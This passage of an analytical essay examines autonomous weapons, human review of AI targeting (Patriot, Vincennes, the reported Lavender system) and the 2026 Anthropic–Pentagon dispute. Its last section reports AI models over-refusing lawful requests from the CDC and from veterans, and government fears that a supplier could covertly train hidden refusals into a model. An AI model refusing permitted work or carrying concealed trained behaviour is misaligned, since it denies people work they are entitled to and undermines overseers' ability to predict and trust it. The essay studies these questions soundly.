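An image-recognition program would have correctly reported that these were tanks and that their guns were turning toward the Americans. Everything it had been trained to look for would have been present. But people retell the story because Campbell turned out to be right. If the tanks had held enemy crews, the same hesitation could have killed his own men.

One reply to the argument is that human soldiers also commit atrocities, and that their mercy is unreliable. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves recalled seeing a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Mercy can also be unfair if soldiers show it mainly to people who resemble them. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that although we have to accept people with their biases, we could build robots that enforce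 the law without bias.

Another reply is that engineers can build refusal into a weapon. Arkin's ethical governor does this when it blocks an attack that breaks its rules. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) doubts that engineers can go much further. He argues that today's kind of weapon, even if it learns, stays within limits that people have set. A weapon that could reflect on its orders and disagree with them would be too unpredictable for an army to use.

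Scholz and Galliott propose a weapon that can only call off attacks on clearly protected people and places. Their proposal falls between Bellaby's two cases. The weapon would call off attacks predictably, but it would not replace the hesitation of someone like Campbell, because it could stop only the attacks its software identified as forbidden.

Engineered refusal also depends on who controls the settings, which makes it a much better check on subordinates than on rulers. If a colonel orders drones to fire on a crowd of protesters, limits set by the defence ministry might stop him, but a ministry that wants the protesters dead can change the limits first. A government that relies on soldiers needs hundreds of people to obey such an order, and some may refuse, while one that relies on drones may need only a few engineers.

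Armies may not want many refusals anyway. The makers of EdgeRunner, the military language model, measured how often it refused to answer veterans' questions because they wanted to eliminate the refusals. That is reasonable if the questions are legitimate, but buyers would similarly press the maker of a weapon that often refused to fire to eliminate its refusals. The objection is therefore strongest when the wrongdoer is the state that owns the weapons. Neither reply deals with that case, because soldiers' past atrocities do not show that rulers would be as restrained if they did not need soldiers.

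### Restraint in those who give the orders

Renic and Schwarz open *Crimes of Dispassion* with a letter from the German philosopher Günther Anders to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who felt immense guilt about his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that modern technology was making people like screws in a machine, so that they could take part in killing indirectly and without knowing it.

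Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons will weaken restraint in the people who order killing. They reason that restraint in war depends partly on people seeing their victims as human and feeling responsible for their deaths. They say that systematic killing, in which an organisation sorts people into categories and then deals with each category by procedure, weakens both, and that autonomous weapons make killing more systematic.

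This objection would still apply even if the AI had a perfect record. A general's drones could kill 200 conscripts, all lawful targets, in an afternoon to take a hill of little value, and hurt no civilians. If the general had to send her own soldiers, or heard from people who saw the bodies, she might ask whether the hill was worth it.

But strong feelings can destroy restraint as well as support it. Soldiers have massacred villagers out of rage and grief. Distance can also be a reason to demand more care. *Virtues and Rules in War* points out that an act may be permissible for a soldier in the middle of a battle but not for a remote pilot, who can wait because he is safe. It also warns, however, that as technology removes nearly all risk to soldiers, it may distort the norms that guide them.

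The Hiroshima case supports both sides. Eatherly's guilt shows that a person can feel responsible for a small part in a systematic killing. But he felt it afterwards, and the presence of human crews had not prevented the bombing. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to compare similar commanders with and without autonomous weapons to see which group ordered more attacks or accepted more civilian deaths. Without such a study, the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

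### The claim that machines would spare more civilians

Arkin thinks machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because fear and the desire for revenge would not affect them. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* stresses that his standard is the average soldier, not moral perfection. It says he bases his view of soldiers mainly on a 2006 study from the US Army Surgeon General's office. In that study, troops in Iraq admitted to war crimes, said they had seen others that nobody reported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime.

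Those answers show that there is room for improvement, but not that a machine would do better. Schieman says it is hard to tell whether the advantages Arkin lists would improve compliance with the law. French adds that such crimes are the exception in disciplined units, and that better training could make them rarer. Arkin's robots would therefore have to be compared with better-trained soldiers as well as with today's.

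Sparrow rejects the average soldier's conduct as an ethical standard. Even if soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, he argues, that does not justify someone who deliberately or negligently kills two. We can demand that soldiers never kill civilians on purpose, because they can always refrain. He is right about deliberate killing, but nobody can avoid every accident, and a carefully designed machine's mistakes would be more like accidents. Sparrow could answer that using a machine that will predictably hit some civilians is negligent, but that depends on how much risk an army may impose on them.

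Some defenders of remote weapons appeal to civilians' own wishes. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that choosing the lesser of two threats is not real consent. That seems right, though the choice is still evidence about which threat is worse.

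### Simpson and Müller on tolerable risk

Simpson and Müller defend some autonomous weapons without assuming that fewer deaths are always better. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. Lenman compares two policies, E and F, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
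| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes one million people five times more likely to die than if nobody had acted. They could reasonably object that others are benefiting at their expense. Under G, everyone is safer than before, though some gain more than others. H would be fairer than G, so a government should choose H if it can.

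Sending robots to war is like G, according to Simpson and Müller. The attacker's soldiers escape danger entirely, while civilians on the other side still face some. Let *r*₁ be a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed by an all-human army, and *r*₂ the risk from an army that uses robots. The robots must meet two conditions:

*r*₂ < *r*₁, and *r*₂ is as low as is technologically feasible.

If they do, the army may use them as far as risk is concerned, even though they will sometimes kill civilians. Simpson and Müller compare this to building a dam above a village that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before.

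They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, especially in the air, underwater and on nearly uninhabited land. Sparrow, who wants a ban, agrees that robots might identify lawful targets more reliably than people when the targets are ships, tanks or aircraft in a defined area. He does not expect this in urban combat.

The conditions apply to an army's operations as a whole, so a weapon that makes each attack safer for civilians can still fail to meet them if the army attacks much more often.

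A lower average risk is not enough either. Suppose a human army would expose each of a million civilians to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, causing about 100 deaths. Robots would reduce the risk to 1 in 30,000 for 900,000 of them. But the robots would often mistake farm tools for rifles, so the other 100,000, who are farmers, would face a risk of 1 in 2,500. Total deaths would fall to about 70, while deaths among farmers would rise from 10 to 40. The farmers are in the same position as the unlucky million under F, and by Simpson and Müller's own reasoning they have a complaint.

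Finally, *r*₁ rests on the assumption that the war would happen anyway. If a government starts a war only because robots spare its own troops, the fair comparison is with peace. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and do not claim to have answered it. They conclude, "Regulate; don't ban". *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also opposes a ban, at least for now, and argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons, even apart from military advantage and cost.

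### Evidence for a fair comparison

The disagreement between Arkin and his critics is largely about whether *r*₂ would be lower than *r*₁. Researchers could test this by giving the same realistic situations to soldiers, soldiers advised by software, and software alone, and counting the wrongful attacks in each group. Including the advised soldiers matters because Simpson and Müller require the lowest feasible risk. If the advised soldiers did best, software alone would fail that requirement even if it did better than soldiers alone.

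Researchers would also need records from real wars, including the total number of attacks and independent investigations of who died. They should look at which civilians a weapon endangers and what kind of mistake it makes. French mentions that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got Google's image software to classify a turtle as a rifle. The kind of mistake matters because civilians who have learned not to run toward a nervous sentry still cannot guard against mistakes that no human would make.

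The closest public figures fall well short of this. The Pentagon data on Maven compared people with software at identifying objects, and people did better, but identifying an object is only part of deciding whether to attack it. Hit rates for Ukrainian drones measure how often they reached a target, not how often it was the right one. Nobody can calculate an error rate from deaths like those in Zaporizhzhia without a reliable count of the AI-guided drones used in that war.

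French also notes that Arkin's claim is hard to test while the robots he compares with real soldiers are hypothetical. Simpson and Müller cite researchers who disagree even about whether drones with human pilots have reduced civilian deaths. Arkin may be right about some settings, but his claim is still a prediction.

### What each argument would forbid

None of the four objections gives much reason to forbid every autonomous weapon. An incoming missile has nobody on board, so a Phalanx gun that shoots one down has no victim whose dignity it could violate, and a sailor would have little reason to refuse to fire.

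The right-reasons argument counts against any weapon that chooses which people to kill, even when those people are the crews of tanks or ships. But it would not forbid a weapon that behaved far better than soldiers. The dignity argument covers the same weapons, and Sparrow thinks it justifies banning them. If these weapons are only tools, the case for a ban is strongest for those that search so widely that their commander has decided almost nothing about who will die.

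The argument from refusal supports a narrower ban on weapons that hunt for individual people, especially where a government could use them against its own population. It is a weaker argument against weapons that attack warships, because such weapons would be of little use for repression.

Restraint, by contrast, depends more on how an army organises killing than on whether a person approves each strike. A staff that approves hundreds of targets a day could lose its restraint without using any autonomous weapons. Banning such weapons would not solve that problem, though limiting the number of attacks might help.

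Simpson and Müller's argument implies that armies may not use any particular weapon that fails to reduce the risk to civilians, but it does not rule out any whole class of weapons. If armies had to demonstrate the reduction before using a weapon, they could not now send one to hunt for people in a city, but they might be able to justify one that attacks warships far from any shipping lane.

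## What a human operator's approval adds

Armies and their suppliers often answer worries about AI in targeting by promising that a person approves every attack. The protection this gives depends on how many wrong targets that person rejects.

Suppose targeting software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 of the errors lets 10 wrong targets through, while one who catches only 10 lets 90 through. In both cases, the army can truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

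Counting refusals will not show a supervisor which reviewer is better, as a third reviewer makes clear.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets refused | Correct targets refused | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Hurried | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Refuses 100 entries at random | 10 | 90 | 90 |

The careful reviewer and the random one each refuse 100 entries, so their records look the same. To tell them apart, someone has to investigate the targets afterwards, or add known errors to the list and see how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners the second way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

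A poor reviewer can be worse than none. If the analysts who prepare the list take less care because they expect someone to check it, the number of wrong entries might rise from 100 to 150. The hurried reviewer, still catching one in ten, would then approve 135 of them.

### What a reviewer needs

An operator's approval is a decision only if she could have found a good reason to refuse and acted on it. To do that, she needs time, competence, the power to refuse, and information that does not come from the software.

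Time is the easiest of these to measure. A reviewer who handles 1,000 entries in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each. The US Army's goal for Maven was 1,000 decisions an hour, which would give each person in a cell of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else. That may be enough time to confirm a tank in an open field, but not to find out whether an enemy unit still uses an office above a shop.

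Wood and Rebera give an example of useful independent information. Software flags a man as a threat, but a guard looks at the video and sees that the man is unarmed. If the guard's screen showed only a name and a score of 92, he would have nothing to check the score against, and his approval would only repeat the software's answer.

A competent reviewer knows the kind of target and the ways the software fails. An analyst who has learned that Maven performs poorly in snow, for example, will check a winter image more carefully. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that effective control requires both a person who knows what the technology is doing and equipment that a trained person can use competently.

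Miller adds that people's roles must let them exercise moral judgement responsibly. A sergeant may have an hour to decide, good drone footage and ten years' experience, and still approve a bad target because her commander punishes delay.

### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The standard military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft. In March they hit a British Tornado, killing both men on board, and in April a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as enemy missiles.

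*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the deaths to a chain of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the units routinely favoured the automatic settings. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that its training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Because the crew lacked time and some of the necessary skills, excessive trust in a computer is too simple an explanation for the deaths.

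People can also trust a computer too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. The US Navy's inquiry made a narrower finding, that the system's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending.

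Researchers call the tendency to reject good advice from a machine *algorithm aversion*. Telling every crew to distrust its computer might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

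In most test rounds, participants then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched answers. They compared this with an index of each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores switched after 20 percent of the AI's suggestions. The rate was 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. They think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people who know more understand its limits.

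These percentages include cases where someone dropped a wrong answer because the AI suggested the right one, so they measure how much the AI influenced people, not how often it misled them. People who were less skilled at the task also switched more often. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25 percent of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18 percent for those who got every practice round right.

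Kahn and her co-authors came closer to measuring automation bias itself. In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

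Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of practice answers right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for skill at the task. But the civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

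The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion much more common than bias. That figure is doubtful. The calculation uses about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

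These results may not carry over to a targeting office, because about half of the suggestions in the experiments were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently very accurate. An analyst who has spent three weeks with software that gets nine targets in ten right may check its suggestions less carefully than a cadet taking a 12-minute survey. The experiments also could not test whether people overlook things that the software fails to flag, such as a school next to the target.

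Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and others in which members of the US military trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how armies should use and oversee it. That is mildly encouraging, but the surveys measured attitudes, not how carefully people check AI.

### The Lavender case

The best-known account of hurried approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the account in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database has a copy, *‘Lavender’* (2024).

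According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be one. Four of the officers said it marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that 90 percent had ties to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

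One officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. He checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from his stamp of approval. The attack still had to pass a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in less than three eight-hour shifts each. Spending half an hour on each person would take 18,500 hours, or 37 ten-hour days for 50 analysts. A large army could do that much work, so the shortage of time was partly a choice about staff. Another officer defended that choice, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

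If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, but this is a rough estimate. B. said that the army lowered the score needed for an attack on days when it ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of a militant brought police and civil defence workers onto the list. A lower cut-off would probably have raised the share of errors above what the sample showed. The estimate also does not show how many of these people the army attacked.

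The check that B. described could catch very few errors. If 10 of the 100 wrong entries in the earlier example were women, a reviewer who checked only that the target was male would catch those 10 and approve the other 90. B. also said that a common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother. An officer who listened for a male voice on that phone would hear the son or brother and approve the attack, because the check relied on the same phone that had led the software to the wrong person.

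The Israeli military (IDF) denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" and that the IDF did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It also said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently.

The statement about directives and B.'s account could both be true, because soldiers do not always follow directives. The denial that software predicted who was a militant is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli military data-science commander described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions.

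Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says a full assessment would require access to the military's systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would make independent checks more important.

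The officers said that the army expected them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. If they are right, automation bias is not the main explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. Training the reviewers to be more sceptical would then do little good unless the army also changed its procedures.

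B. also gave a reason to doubt that slower human review would have been better. He trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort a review. That is a reason to choose reviewers carefully or have a second person check their work, but it doesn't justify having nobody check whether the man on the list was a fighter.

### Tracking and tracing

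Diplomats and campaigners often say that weapons must remain under *meaningful human control*, which is enough control for people to direct a system's use of force and answer for it. Miller points out that "meaningful" can mean either that the control is effective or that people use it to do what is morally right. A commander whose troops carry out a massacre he ordered has control only in the first sense.

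In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The first, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, a commander may want to hold fire if children enter a courtyard. To track her reason, a drone must turn away when they do, so one that cannot detect children fails the condition even if she approved its launch.

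The other condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A Phalanx gun defending a ship on an empty sea might satisfy both while firing automatically. An army could also have someone approve every strike and still fail both. According to the officers, Lavender did not adjust when a phone changed hands, so it failed the tracking condition in those cases. B. could not know why the software had marked a particular man, so he is a poor candidate for the person the tracing condition requires. The commanders who knew the sample's error rate and authorised the lists anyway are better candidates.

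One difficulty with the tracking condition is that a system can respond to some reasons and miss others, and the philosophers do not say how much control is enough. Miller accepts that control is a matter of degree. He would consider the weapon's range and force, whether civilians are nearby, and whether the weapon can change its own behaviour during a mission. He would prohibit weapons that no human supervises, but might allow some that a person watches and can stop.

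### The American standard

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander may exercise that judgment when she decides to launch the weapon.

The 2023 text replaced a 2012 version. According to Breaking Defense, it added ethical principles, a working group and a flowchart for officials, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored both aircraft experiments, headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy at the time.

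The directive partly covers tracking by requiring a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions and to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. This makes the weapon respond to the commander's intentions but does not ensure that the weapon would respond to the presence of children in a courtyard.

The directive also helps with tracing, because it requires trained operators and controls they can readily understand. For some kinds of autonomous weapon, senior officials must approve the project before development and again before the weapon enters service. An inquiry could therefore start with identifiable people, though an official who approved a weapon two years before a strike may have known nothing about the place where it happened. Because the directive covers weapons, it does not clearly apply to decision-support software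 like Maven.

The 2023 wording of this standard may change soon, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask how he would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgement. Tan's July article in Just Security described the update as pending. The 90 days ran out in early September.

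The clause on human judgement could lose much of its value even if an update leaves it in place. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon relies on test results to predict what it will do. If the Pentagon cuts the testing, she can still exercise the same formal judgement, but she will know less about what she is approving.

### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another danger of weak approval. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and the organisations behind it.

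One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them during an emergency. Much of the public discussion still centred on pilot error.

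A targeting reviewer is in a similar position if her unit gives her a score and 20 seconds to decide. Her name is on the approval, while the people who chose the threshold, bought the software and set the pace of work may not appear in the strike record. Her commanders may find a powerless reviewer useful, because her review takes little time and gives investigators someone to blame.

Some reviewers do deserve blame, as Sergeant Adler did in the warehouse example for marking a target "verified" despite what she had seen. Investigators of an AI-assisted attack therefore need to know not only that the reviewer signed off, but also how long the reviewer had to decide, what they could see, what training they had received, and what happened to the last person in their job who refused a target.

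## Who may set a military model's limits: the Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, disagreed about what an AI system should refuse to do. In 2026 the dispute reached two federal courts. One ruled for Anthropic and the other for the government.

### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With those two limits in place, the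 Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

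An Anthropic executive then spoke to one of the Pentagon's software vendors and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState, a conservative news site, media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officials later cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

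On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in a California district court and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

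### How Anthropic's limits worked

A company can limit a model through its contract, software that monitors requests, or training. If an officer broke the contract by connecting Claude Gov to an armed drone, the contract would not stop the drone, and Anthropic might never find out because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov's monitoring software cannot block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

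Training is different because it affects the model's answers directly. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, even though nobody had broken a contract or meant any harm. Anthropic had to work with the agency and other firms to fix the problem.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designations in the California case. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By August the government had largely abandoned that claim. It did not dispute that a delivered model stays the same, that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

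The government still feared that Anthropic could secretly train its moral views into a model before delivery. Testing would reveal many of the resulting refusals but perhaps not all, as the experiments on fine-tuned models suggest. Any supplier could do the same, though. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company.

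### Why the two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The statute in her case, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that the statute is aimed at covert acts, so a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

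On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law that applied in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and to anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, because this training controls how Claude functions. The majority called this a "certainty" as well as a risk. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the majority held that the statute applies to a supplier's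 conduct regardless of motive.

A practical argument supports this reading. If a planner asks a model which of 12 radar sites to strike first and it refuses to answer, the plan will be late whether an enemy agent planted the refusal or an engineer, for reasons of conscience, trained the model to refuse.

But this reading would also cover a manufacturer that builds a missile not to arm within 100 metres of its launcher, because that manufacturer, too, deliberately controls how the missile functions. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling turns a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The Secretary would presumably never call the missile's safety feature a security risk, but under this reading the manufacturer depends mainly on his judgement for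 protection, because the definition does not exclude such features.

Henderson argued that, in context, "manipulate" refers to subversive or deceptive interference, which does not include a company openly enforcing known restrictions. A military planner can buy a different model for a task that Claude is known to refuse but cannot plan around a hidden fault, so her reading is more persuasive for Anthropic's two published limits. The majority's concern is more serious for refusals that nobody predicted, such as when a model treats a lawful question about blast damage as forbidden. EdgeRunner's makers found with veterans' queries that such refusals are a real problem for soldiers.

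The different statutes explain why the courts disagreed about the meaning of a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about retaliation. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing the "all lawful purposes" clause. Lin found that the government would not have taken the same measures over the refusal alone. She pointed to Michael's memorandum, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and to an email he sent Amodei on 4 March saying that they were "very close" to a deal.

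The timing fits both explanations, because Trump and Hegseth acted on the day of the contract deadline, which was also the day after Amodei's public statement. The memorandum mentions the press, but it also lists Anthropic's contract terms among the reasons the risk had grown. The refusal could well explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It does not explain well the order barring contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

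On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

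### The case for state control

The D.C. Circuit warned that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation and that an unconstrained one might invent targets. Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance these risks. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, so a company that decides which lawful operations an army may carry out has power without democratic control.

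Wei and Shu (2026) develop this argument in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They point out that the state remains legally accountable for military action even when it relies on a private company's model. The company can narrow the army's options, with or without bad intentions, by training refusals into the model, changing the model in an update or threatening to withdraw it. Wei and Shu conclude that the state should control the rules on refusals and use, and should be able to replace any supplier's model without changing those rules.

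Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such control would be especially troubling because an officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Amodei has said that the limits concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. If Michael's account is accurate, though, offering exceptions would have given the company a part in operational decisions, which a flat prohibition would not.

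The democratic argument gives the government authority over its forces, but it does not establish that a company must build whatever those forces want. Even Thayer (2026), who criticised Lin's decision for giving too little weight to operational uncertainty, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

"Lawful" may also permit more than it seems to. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each target. In most cases, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide whether a use was lawful. But state control can still include limits. Wei and Shu's design would not let any model trigger a lethal action without an authorised person's prior approval.

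### The case for a maker's right to refuse

Amodei gave different reasons for his two limits. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that this judgement came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A maker often knows more than its customer about how a product fails. Even the Anthropic model that did best in the tests by Li and colleagues sometimes recommended unlawful actions.

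This argument depends on facts that tests can check. If Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on realistic trials and a later model passed them, the reason for the limit would disappear. The Pentagon might also know more than Anthropic about the conditions in which it would use the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. She and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability justified the Pentagon's caution about Anthropic, but it is also a good reason to keep such a model out of autonomous weapons, whoever makes it.

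The surveillance limit rests partly on reliability too, because Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei argued mainly that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a political judgement, and AI engineers have no special authority to make it for the country. They may still refuse to take part in something legal that they think is wrong.

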